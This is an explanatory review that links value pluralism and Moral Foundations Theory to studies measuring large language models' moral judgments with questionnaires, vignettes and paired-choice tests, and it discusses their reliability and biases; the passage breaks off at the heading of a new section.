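# Value pluralism and moral foundations in deployed large language models

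## Moral foundations, value pluralism and how a chatbot is put together

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, as do many tools for tutoring, customer service and office work. Many of the questions people bring to these systems have a moral side, such as whether to report a colleague, what children owe an ageing parent, or what to think of a new law. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the same moral survey to 21 models from six developers and found that they weighed moral considerations differently from one another and from a sample of Americans.

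The terms for describing such differences come from two older debates. Philosophers have long argued over whether there is one basic value or several. More recently, psychologists have tried to find out which considerations people's moral judgments are based on.

### One value or several

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one master value. Monism is the view that there is only one basic value. A utilitarian who thinks that only happiness matters in the end is a monist. Kant is also a monist on one common reading, because he derived every duty from a single principle. The British philosopher W. D. Ross was a pluralist. He held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and repairing harm we have done, and that nothing more basic unites them. Nearly everyone accepts that friendship, knowledge and liberty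 are all worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), the dispute is whether they matter separately or only because each contributes to something deeper.

One unresolved argument for pluralism starts from regret. Suppose someone rightly breaks a promise to a friend to help an injured stranger. If the two options differed only in how much they contained of one value, the person chose more of it over less, and it is hard to see what there is to regret. Yet regret seems reasonable here. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker concluded that the rejected option held a different kind of value, which the better option does not replace. Thomas Hurka replied for the monists that if I give ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another, the second person gets nothing, and I can regret that even if pleasure is all that counts. His reply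 explains why people feel regret, but not why the loss should be a moral one, since on the monist's own account the world contains more of what matters. Monists can also object that a bare list of values does not explain what makes each item a value.

Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), the Oxford historian of ideas, did more than anyone to bring pluralism into political thought. He took monism to rest on three assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarises: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and all the true answers are compatible. Berlin denied all three. He held that liberty can conflict with equality or public order, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, and that these conflicts do not show that somebody has misunderstood one of the values. He also called values incommensurable, meaning that there is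 no common scale for measuring them and no rule that always puts one of them first.

Choosing between incommensurable values need not be arbitrary, because, as the philosopher Ruth Chang points out, incommensurable things can still be compared. Two things are incommensurable if there is no common unit of value by which to compare them precisely; they are incomparable only if no relation of comparison, such as "better than" or "as good as", can hold between them at all. Most people would judge, without any such unit, that saving a life outweighs a small discourtesy. Pluralists have explained less well how people make these judgments in hard cases. Many appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for good judgment about particular situations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism warns that this may only move the mystery somewhere else. This is a practical difficulty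 for anyone writing rules for a machine because, if Berlin was right, no fixed ranking of values will give the right answer in every case.

Value pluralism differs from moral relativism, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines relativism, in the sense that matters here, as the thesis that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some person or group. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, rejected this view, denying that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. He thought that the number of human values is finite (perhaps 74, or 122, or 26) and that anyone with enough imagination can see why another person pursues one of them. He found Nazi values detestable and thought they had to be fought, by war if necessary, but he insisted that one could understand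 how people full of false beliefs came to hold them. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, writes that pluralists, unlike relativists, hold that there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value.

Berlin distinguished pluralism from relativism by saying that relativism makes other people's values unintelligible, but I can understand that you like your coffee black without sharing the taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin raises this objection and adds that it is unclear how he could call values both human creations and objective. It is clearer to separate the question of how many basic values there are from the question of whether their validity depends on who holds them, because answering the first does not settle the second.

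The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) made a third claim, also often called pluralism, about people rather than values. He held that conscientious people reach different answers to questions of religion, morality and the good life because the questions are very hard and people bring different life experiences to them. He called the sources of this disagreement the burdens of judgment. He used the term "reasonable pluralism" for cases where the resulting worldviews all accept toleration and the essentials of democracy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Rawls*). Philosophers who build on Rawls assume that such disagreement comes from the normal working of human reason and not simply from prejudice or self-interest (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Reason*). A monist can accept all of this, since she can believe both that there is exactly one master value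 and that decent people will never agree on what it is. For this reason, Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, calls Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading.

Value pluralists and followers of Rawls have different reasons for wanting a chatbot to be even-handed. A pluralist can say that two opposed answers may each reflect something of real value. A follower of Rawls can say that even if one answer is correct, users can reasonably reject it, so a company that serves all of them should hesitate to press it on them. Rawls's argument applies only in part, because he was writing about laws that coerce people and a chatbot coerces nobody. Neither view implies that all answers are equally good. Computer scientists have since used "pluralism" for three things a model might do: set out a range of views, adopt a chosen one, or match the distribution of views in a population.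 *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) adopts these three forms from earlier work.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Value pluralism is a view about what is worth having. Whether people judge as though values were plural is a separate, psychological question, and the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks they do. In 2001 he argued that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, which people then use reasoning to defend. Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) is an attempt to identify these intuitions. Haidt says that he and Craig Joseph first stated the theory in a 2004 paper, and he describes its aim as finding the best candidates for the innate psychological systems on which cultures build their very different virtues and institutions. He developed the theory further with Jesse Graham. According to the theory, everyone shares the same foundations, but upbringing and culture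 determine how much weight each one gets.

The theory began with five foundations and later gained a sixth, liberty. The short definitions below follow Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*. The scenes come from the survey that Kirgis used.

| Foundation | Concern | A scene that breaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | The suffering of others | A teenage boy laughs at an amputee on the subway |
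| Fairness | Justice and proportion | A student copies a classmate's answers in a make-up exam |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | Respect for leadership, tradition and order | A girl defies her father and takes the car after curfew |
| Sanctity | The idea that some things are sacred | A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it for dinner |
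| Liberty | Freedom from coercion | A man tells his fiancée that she must join his political party |

Some researchers call sanctity "purity" and loyalty "ingroup". The list of foundations may be incomplete, as *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions honour and ownership as further candidates.

Psychologists sort the original five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are called individualizing because they protect the welfare and rights of individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are called binding because they hold families, tribes and nations together, sometimes at the individual's expense.

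The grouping became well known through politics. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) proposed as a first approximation that American-style liberals build their virtues on the first two foundations, care and fairness, and conservatives on all five. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) tested the idea in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. In four studies using several methods, liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more equally.

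The finding concerns the balance within each group, not whether conservatives care less about suffering or fairness as such, as readers sometimes assume. Skórski (2026) points out in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* that people who endorse the binding foundations can also endorse the individualizing ones. The finding also complicates efforts to make a model politically neutral, because equal weight on all five foundations may look neutral but is closer to the conservative pattern than the liberal one in the 2009 data.

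### Three instruments

Most attempts to measure the foundations use one of three surveys, and they ask rather different things.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham and colleagues published in 2011, has 30 items in two halves. In the first half, people rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. One care item is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (quoted in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*). In the second half, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as that chastity is an important virtue. The questions in both halves are general, so someone can rate suffering as extremely relevant and still give it little weight in a particular case. The scales can also have low internal consistency. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.61 for care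 and 0.56 for fairness in a Polish version. Alpha measures how closely the items on a scale vary together, and many psychologists want at least 0.7.

Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others rebuilt the questionnaire in 2023. The new version, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Respondents rate equality statements, such as that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and proportionality statements about whether people who work harder should end up with more. The old questionnaire combined the two, although a socialist and a free-market liberal may both value "fairness" and mean opposite policies by it. The MFQ-2 therefore measures six foundations, but they differ from the six in the table above because the questionnaire has no liberty scale.

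The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV), which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, ask respondents to judge scenes instead of principles. In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play, and respondents rate how wrong this is from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Most scenes breach mainly one foundation. Others breach none but are odd, such as a person refusing to replace an old rotary phone, and let researchers check whether a respondent condemns wrongdoing or just anything unusual. Clifford's team gave the scenes to a sample of Americans, whose average ratings serve as the human baseline in Kirgis's comparison. A model far from this baseline therefore differs from Americans of about a decade ago, but not necessarily from people in general.

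### What the critics say

The most radical objection comes from the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, who deny that there are separate foundations. On their theory of dyadic morality, every moral judgment follows one template, in which an agent acts on purpose and a victim suffers for it. People call an act wrong to the extent that they perceive harm in it, and liberals and conservatives differ in where they see harm. A conservative who condemns blasphemy sees damage to souls or to society. In Gray and Schein's experiments, people perceived victims even in acts that researchers had written to be harmless. Gray also objects that the test scenes for sanctity tend to be much stranger than those for care. If people react in a special way to the frozen chicken scene, for example, the reason may be its strangeness.

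Defenders of MFT have three replies. Some people in Haidt's early interviews kept condemning an act after they could no longer name a harm, which suggests that people can perceive harm because they have already judged an act wrong. Defining harm broadly enough to include damage to the soul, the flag and the social order also risks explaining everything by definition. Finally, the foundations predict much of who will condemn what, which a single measure of harm does not do by itself.

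The dispute affects the interpretation of a language model's moral judgments, but not the judgments themselves. If a model rates disloyalty more leniently than people do, Haidt's view is that its answers give loyalty little weight, while Gray and Schein's is that they fail to treat disloyalty as harmful. Even if Haidt is right, the philosophical question of whether there is more than one basic value remains open. People could have six separate intuitions that all reflect a single value, or some of those intuitions could be mistaken.

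A second group of critics accept that there are several foundations but question whether surveys find the same ones everywhere. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the original MFQ's five-factor structure (five clusters of items that rise and fall together) did not appear in a study of 27 countries, and a comparison that included Iranian and American samples found that the questionnaire did not measure the same thing in each. *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that all existing statistical models of the MFQ fit the answers badly.

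Atari's team collected data from 25 populations for the MFQ-2, and Howard and colleagues interpret the results as a challenge to the cross-cultural validity of dividing moral foundations into individualizing and binding ones. Support for care, equality and proportionality was fairly even across populations. Support for authority, loyalty and purity varied most, and purity received more support outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

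The theory's defenders have responded by improving how they measure the foundations. The MFQ-2 performed better than its predecessor across 19 countries and several languages, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* offers a revised model of the old questionnaire that held up in several large samples. These changes improve the measurement of single foundations more than they support the two-group scheme. Researchers still use the scheme. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions on intergroup dishonesty*, for example, averages loyalty, authority and purity into a single "binding" score. That combined score is defensible for Americans, but separate scores are safer for a model that answers users in Cairo or Jakarta.

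### From raw text to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's survey score can depend on how the model was trained, what instructions it was given and how the user asks the questions. In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, and the network picks up the many conflicting moral outlooks in that writing. In post-training, the developer turns the network into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or other models. The developer may take its standard for a good answer from a model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The developer or a client business can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation. A bank might use it to keep the assistant to questions about accounts, and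 a religious school might use it to have the assistant answer from the school's teaching. The user's wording, language and earlier messages also shape the reply. Researchers often send their questions to the model through a programming interface instead of the consumer app, as Kirgis did, so their results may not match what a customer of the bank would see.

A model's "value profile" therefore means only the pattern of weights that researchers estimate from its answers or actions under stated conditions. It does not imply that the model holds convictions, feels disgust at the frozen chicken or would stand by its ratings under pressure. Kirgis calls assigning values to language models fraught, because their answers shift with the wording and language of the question and their training does not aim to reproduce a complete human psychology. He measures them anyway because people will deal with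 these systems as if they were moral agents.

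## Measuring a model's moral foundations with questionnaires and vignettes

The simplest way to estimate a model's value profile is to give it a survey that psychologists wrote for people. In an early attempt, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, all very weak models by current standards. They sent each question separately, with the instructions repeated, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They asked every question 50 times, kept the most common answer, and scored the results with the key that psychologists use for people. To compare a model with a human group, they added up the gaps between the model's five foundation scores and the group's averages. The human groups were American students, South Korean students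 and anonymous online volunteers, each divided by political leaning.

The models' answers looked rather conservative. DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, differed from conservative online volunteers by a total of 1.23 points and from liberal ones by 4.03. PaLM and two smaller versions of GPT-3 were also closest to conservative groups. This may have less to do with politics than it seems, because conservatives weigh the five foundations fairly evenly, as DaVinci2 did when given no other instructions. A model that barely distinguished between the questions would score similarly without favouring tradition. Abdulhai's team suggested another explanation, that GPT-3's training data contained completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives.

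The same team tested whether the scores were related to behaviour. They looked for sentences that each raised the score for one foundation, put each in the prompt, and asked DaVinci2 to donate to Save the Children. The average donation was about $145 with "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", the sentence that raised the loyalty score most. It was $88 with "You do not like to cause harm" and $93 with no added sentence. When told that it was politically conservative, the model usually refused to donate, although research on Americans has found that conservatives donate more than liberals. The experiment shows that one sentence can change both a survey score and a donation, but the sentence may have affected the donation directly, so the experiment does not show that a model's score without an added sentence predicts its behaviour.

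### From a scene to a score

Kirgis used the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV). His prompt describes one scene and lists the five possible ratings, from 0 to 4. He asks the model for the number alone, with an optional comment on the next line. He sends each scene in a separate request, so the order of the scenes cannot affect the ratings.

There are two ways to turn the reply into a score. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a digit, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the reply begins with a single digit, these probabilities show how strongly the model leans towards each rating. Some developers let outside users see the most likely tokens. Where he could, Kirgis took the top three and calculated an expected score:

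$$E_{\text{score}} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k \, p_k$$

Here $s_k$ is a rating and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives it. Kirgis could get these probabilities only for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models (those that answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning). For the other models, Kirgis asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but averaging ten answers is less precise.

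The next step is the comparison with people. For each scene, Kirgis subtracted the average human rating from the model's rating, and then averaged these differences over all the scenes for one foundation:

$$\Delta_{f,p} = \frac{1}{|Q_{f,p}|} \sum_{q \in Q_{f,p}} \left( s_{q,p} - \bar{h}_q \right)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the foundation, $p$ is the company that provides the model, $Q_{f,p}$ is the set of ratings being averaged, $s_{q,p}$ is the model's rating of scene $q$, and $\bar{h}_q$ is the average human rating of that scene. A negative result means the company's models rate breaches of that foundation more leniently than people do.

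In an example with invented numbers, a model is given a scene about disloyalty and assigns a probability of 0.08 to the rating 0, 0.70 to the rating 1, and 0.20 to the rating 2. Its expected score is 0.08 × 0 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.10. Kirgis's formula does not rescale the three probabilities to add up to one, so the missing 0.02 counts as zero and the score is slightly too low (rescaling would give 1.12).

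| Invented loyalty scene | Model | People | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.10 | 1.90 | −0.80 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.10 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 1.40 | −0.50 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.80 | −0.63 |

On a four-point scale, the hypothetical model rates disloyalty about two-thirds of a point more leniently than people do. Subtracting the human ratings matters because some scenes are worse than others. If people also rate the loyalty scenes as fairly minor, a low raw score for loyalty is not evidence that the model is unusual.

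### How far models differ from people and from each other

In a study published in November 2025, Kirgis had 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI rate 116 scenes. The newest models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The models ranked the foundations broadly as people did, but on average they rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the human sample, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Most models scored the odd but harmless scenes, such as the one with the rotary phone, near zero. The models from xAI and Meta rated these scenes at least as severely as people did, so some of their severity may be a reaction to anything unusual.

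To see which models resembled each other, Kirgis used principal component analysis, which compresses many ratings into the few dimensions along which the models differ most. The main dimension mostly reflected loyalty. The second separated models that were harsher about sanctity from those harsher about fairness and liberty. Models from the same company tended to cluster together, and OpenAI's models, except the old GPT-3.5, formed a particularly clear cluster. The models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average, as were the smaller and earlier models from every company.

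Kirgis found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average, placing more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. He considers this perhaps the paper's most important finding, but the evidence for it is thin. He tested only two models each from DeepSeek and xAI, and the larger models in his sample are often also newer, with different post-training. Abdulhai and colleagues had found nearly the opposite effect of size, with the large DaVinci2 closer to people than the small versions of GPT-3. But DaVinci3, which they believed OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, was further from people than DaVinci2. The two studies suggest that post-training matters more than size, but neither was designed to separate their effects.

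The models cluster by company, as one would expect if post-training caused their differences, but Kirgis acknowledges that he could not vary the training to test this. He suggests that loyalty scores are low because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for, but he does not test this either. He also had only Clifford's American sample to compare the models with. An appendix describes the data as 16 sets of responses to 100 questions instead of 21 models and 116 scenes, so it is unclear whether the map of the models uses all the data.

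A different human sample could change the comparison considerably. A model that looks lenient about disloyalty compared with Americans might look less unusual compared with Norwegians. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses questionnaire answers collected from 1,282 Norwegians in 2021. On scales that run from 6 to 36, they scored loyalty, authority and purity 5 to 7 points lower than care and fairness, or about one point per question. These questionnaire scores do not fit into Kirgis's formula, but they show how wide the gap can be in an ordinary population.

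### Does a model give the same ratings twice?

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (January 2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested whether models rate the same scenes consistently. They gave 90 of the scenes to six models (GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral) through the ordinary chat websites. They shuffled the scenes into five different orders, called blocks, and each model completed all five within five hours, giving a rating and a one-sentence reason for every scene. This produced 450 ratings per model and 2,700 in total. The paper gives 2,700 as the number per model in one place, but its other figures confirm 450.

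Fairness breaches received the highest average severity rating, 2.86 out of 4, and loyalty breaches the lowest, 1.50. The paper's discussion gives liberty as the lowest, which contradicts its results. All six models rated breaches of care and fairness as more severe than breaches of the three binding foundations.

| Model | Average rating | Individualizing minus binding | ICC, all scenes | ICC, loyalty |
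| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.29 | 0.74 | .77 | .46 |
| Claude 3 | 2.26 | 0.93 | .76 | .57 |
| Grok 3 | 2.26 | 0.53 | .76 | .56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.69 | 0.84 | .73 | .38 |
| Mistral | 2.27 | 0.60 | .69 | .34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.10 | 0.59 | .51 | .05 |

The last two columns give the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes rather than between blocks. It would be 1 if a model rated every scene the same way in all five blocks. Overall it ranged from .51 for Gemini to .77 for GPT-4, which is moderate to good. Gemini's ICC for loyalty was close to zero, so its ratings of disloyal acts in one block barely predicted which of those acts it would rate higher in the next.

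Gemini's reliability (ICC) for loyalty was near zero, but its average rating was 1.42, close to that of the other models. Reliability also falls when a model gives nearly every scene the same rating, because the variation between scenes is then small relative to the variation between runs. A model could switch between 1 and 2 at random across all the loyalty scenes, get an ICC near zero, and still have a steady average. The average is therefore safer to use than the rating of any single scene.

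Some features of the design probably made the models look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. In the opening prompt, the team told each model that its answers should reflect consistent, learned patterns of moral reasoning. Each block also ran as one long conversation, so the model could see its earlier ratings. The team reports setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, although consumer chat websites do not normally offer that setting.

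Oliver and colleagues emphasise how stable and similar the models' profiles are, while Kirgis emphasises how much they differ. This is mostly because they compared different things. Oliver's team compared each model with itself over five blocks, then compared the raw profiles across models. All the profiles have high fairness and low loyalty, partly because the models are similar and partly because the scenes differ in severity. Kirgis subtracted the human ratings, which removes much of this common pattern, and then used a method designed to find the directions of greatest difference. The similarity that Oliver's team found is real, but without a human baseline they cannot show that models care less about loyalty than people do.

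Oliver's team also found differences between models, as Kirgis did. The gap between individualizing and binding scores varied by model, and the models disagreed most about the binding foundations, especially sanctity. Grok 3 had the smallest gap, which fits Kirgis's finding that xAI's models were closer to the human average. DeepSeek had the second-largest gap, which fits less well because Kirgis placed it near the human average too.

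### Do the questionnaire and the vignettes agree?

A survey can be reliable, giving consistent results, without being valid, which means measuring what it is supposed to measure. One way to assess whether these surveys measure anything like moral foundations in a model is to check whether two instruments that should measure the same thing agree. In people, they agree moderately. Someone who rates loyalty as highly relevant on the MFQ tends to judge disloyal acts harshly in the vignettes.

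Nunes, Almeida and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024). In each run, the model answered the questionnaire and 68 vignettes in one conversation. They did 100 runs with the questionnaire first and 100 with the vignettes first, and treated each run as if it were one human respondent. They had planned to include Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but neither gave enough usable answers.

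Within each survey, the models' answers were about as consistent as human answers. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.81 for GPT-4 on the questionnaire and 0.72 on the vignettes. Claude 2.1 had only 0.46 on the questionnaire but 0.91 on the vignettes, and people had 0.74 and 0.87. But the models' questionnaire scores barely predicted their vignette ratings. R², the share of variation in the ratings that the scores account for, was below .08 in nearly every case and reached about .10 for loyalty and liberty in Claude. In Clifford's human data it ranged from .17 to .38. The few links that did appear were mostly between different foundations. Claude's purity score, for example, predicted its ratings for every group of scenes. Nunes's team concluded that the models were moral hypocrites, meaning that they endorse values in the abstract but do not apply them to cases.

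The test doesn't support that conclusion. The two surveys correlate across two hundred people because their different upbringings and convictions affect their answers to both. Two hundred runs of GPT-4 all come from the same model and differ only by random draws. Even if a model had completely coherent values, scoring high on care and low on loyalty in both surveys, the correlation between the surveys across its runs would be about zero. To show hypocrisy, one would need to compare many different models and see whether those with high loyalty scores on the questionnaire also judge disloyal acts harshly.

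The result is still informative, because the high alphas mean that some runs were harsher than others across a whole set of items. This may have happened because the model could see its earlier answers and kept answering similarly. These differences between runs did not carry over from the questionnaire to the vignettes, even within one conversation. Claude's purity result looks more like general strictness than a particular concern with purity. A researcher who replaces 200 survey participants with 200 runs of a chatbot should therefore expect the usual relationships between moral attitudes to disappear.

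Kirgis's data allow a rough version of the better test, since he had many models, though only one survey. Across his models, average scores for loyalty, authority and sanctity were correlated, as Moral Foundations Theory predicts for the binding foundations. Care and fairness were not strongly correlated, although the theory predicts they should be, and care correlated with authority and sanctity instead. In the Norwegian sample, care and fairness correlated at .61 and the binding foundations correlated with each other at .64 to .67, while correlations between the two groups were only .08 to .37. Kirgis suspects that the unexpected correlations arise because every developer tries to prevent toxic output. They would also arise if some models rated everything more harshly than others, since those models would score high on both care and sanctity. Under either explanation, the division into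 two groups fits the models less well than it fits Norwegians, which is another reason to score each foundation separately.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that can detect moral foundations in a network's internal activity. This evidence is not conclusive, because a network can represent loyalty clearly but give it little weight. How closely a model's stated values match its choices when two values conflict is a separate question.

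### When the form of the question changes the answer

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measures how the form of a question affects a model's answer. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 1.35 million questions, using 20 moral dilemmas instead of the MFV scenes. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers when asked whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it, but many models did not. To find out why, Huang separately varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels.

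Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest inconsistency, 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Of this, 0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and 0.21 a bias towards whichever option came last. A version of GPT-5.6 called Luna seemed nearly free of bias, at 0.08, on the usual test, which swaps the question round. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced everything else, Luna still leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42. Auditors relying on the usual test would have passed Luna and failed Sonnet. Changing the labels could also turn a model's preference for the first option into a preference for the last.

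Ratings on a scale held up much better. Huang asked for ratings in 24 different forms, varying the wording, the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100) and its direction. The typical spread between forms was 0.10 to 0.21, on a measure running from −1 to 1. The ratings also agreed well with what the models decided when they could answer in their own words. This supports the vignettes, which use ratings rather than verdicts. But Kirgis and Oliver's team each used a single form of the question, so their figures include whatever bias that form has. Translating the question can also change the scores.

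In the most recent test with the vignettes themselves, models had to choose between scenes instead of rating them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed each model two scenes that breach different foundations and asked which was morally worse. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 between January and April 2026. They split care into physical and emotional care, which gave seven principles and 21 possible pairs. They made six sets of these pairs, from severe breaches to mild ones, and presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 12 sets of choices per model and 60 across the five models. Like Kirgis, they read the probabilities of the first token, here "1" or "2".

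The team wanted to know whether the model's choices fit any ranking. A ranking requires transitivity, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Because a model's choices are probabilities, they used three versions of this requirement. $P_{xy}$ is the probability that the model calls a breach of $x$ worse than a breach of $y$.

- In the weakest version, there must be a single ranking such that $P_{xy} \geq 0.5$ whenever $x$ stands above $y$. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
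- The strict version demands $P_{xy} \geq 0.9$ for the same pairs, so the model must follow its ranking firmly. Only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- The third version allows several rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice. Among other things, this requires $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1$ for any three principles. Thirteen sets passed.

The third version is relevant to value pluralism because a model that serves a divided public might reasonably answer from several rankings. The low pass rate suggests that these models were not doing that in any orderly way.

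Sixty per cent on the weakest version is well above chance. If a coin decided each of the 21 pairs, only 5,040 of the roughly two million possible outcomes (one in 416) would form a consistent ranking. The choices clearly have some structure, but much of it depended on which scene came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking or made it inconsistent in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok judged breaches of physical care the worst of all in one order and second-least bad in the other, although the scenes and wording were the same.

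When Wasson's team averaged over all 12 sets, the rankings of four of the five models became consistent, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. These four average rankings were nearly identical, but none matched any of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact of averaging and conclude that the shared moral hierarchy is an illusion.

Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results is the standard way to cancel out a preference for the first option, and a pattern that emerges after this correction is not necessarily false. The average may fairly describe how GPT-5.2 leans over thousands of conversations, but it is a poor predictor of the answer one user will get by asking once. Part of the ranking may also reflect the scenes themselves. Clifford's respondents rated the physical care scenes as more serious than the loyalty scenes in all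 six sets, so a model could rank care above loyalty by responding to severity alone.

Another concern is that models have probably been trained on the vignettes, which have been public since 2015, or on discussions of them. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 published moral scenarios, some of them from the vignettes, and changed a few words so that the meaning changed a lot. In one, a person cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, went from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points for humans, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1.

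These models are old and one is small, so newer ones may well read the altered scenes correctly. The models in Kirgis's study come from roughly the same period, so the result is a reason for caution about their close agreement with people, which a model can reach by recognising familiar wording. Memorisation does not explain the loyalty gap, because memorised human ratings would pull a model towards the human average, and on loyalty the models are well below it.

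Irrelevant material seems to affect models' answers less than a change in the form of the question. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used language models to help write 1,000 new cases, drawing on the moral foundations to cover many kinds of concern. They then added distractions, such as an unrelated story, pointless details or an old chat history, and asked eight current models to list the morally relevant features of each case. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is compatible with the unstable choices that Wasson's team found, because a model can consistently identify that an employee has betrayed his company and still be inconsistent about whether that is worse than copying in an exam.

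### Testing newer models

The five models in Wasson's study all date from 2025, and no vignette scores seem to have been published for models released in 2026. Such scores have become harder to collect in one respect. Wasson's team had to leave out Claude because Anthropic does not reveal token probabilities, and had to switch off reasoning in the other models because the method reads the answer before any reasoning happens. But many people now use models that reason before they reply. In Huang's tests, reasoning changed the biases without reliably removing them, though Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, and its moral position hardly moved.

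Asking a model the same questions repeatedly and counting its answers still works. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used this method in October 2026 to give a different survey to four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers sent each question as a single message without a system prompt and read the digit in the reply. Reasoning was off for three of the models but could not be turned off for Opus. For each model and version of the survey, at most one of the 9,600 replies lacked a usable rating. Two years earlier, Nunes's team had discarded all but three of Gemini Pro's 200 attempts.

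At ten answers per scene, Kirgis's 116 scenes would take 1,160 short requests per model. Asking in several forms, as Huang did, would multiply that total but keep it manageable. Collecting the human data would cost more, because someone would have to survey new samples in several countries, using newly written scenes that no model has been trained on.

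## Which values models favour when values conflict

A model can rate both honesty and kindness as extremely important, but those ratings don't show which it would favour when a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. Researchers therefore distinguish stated preferences, the values a model endorses when asked, from revealed preferences, the values its choices imply. When a request sets two good values against each other, no answer fully satisfies both, and the reply shows which one the model favoured in that case.

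Wasson's team similarly made models choose which of two wrongs was worse, but those models were judging other people's conduct. In many of the studies below, the model has to do something itself, such as write a text, carry out an order or refuse.

### Requests that pull in two directions

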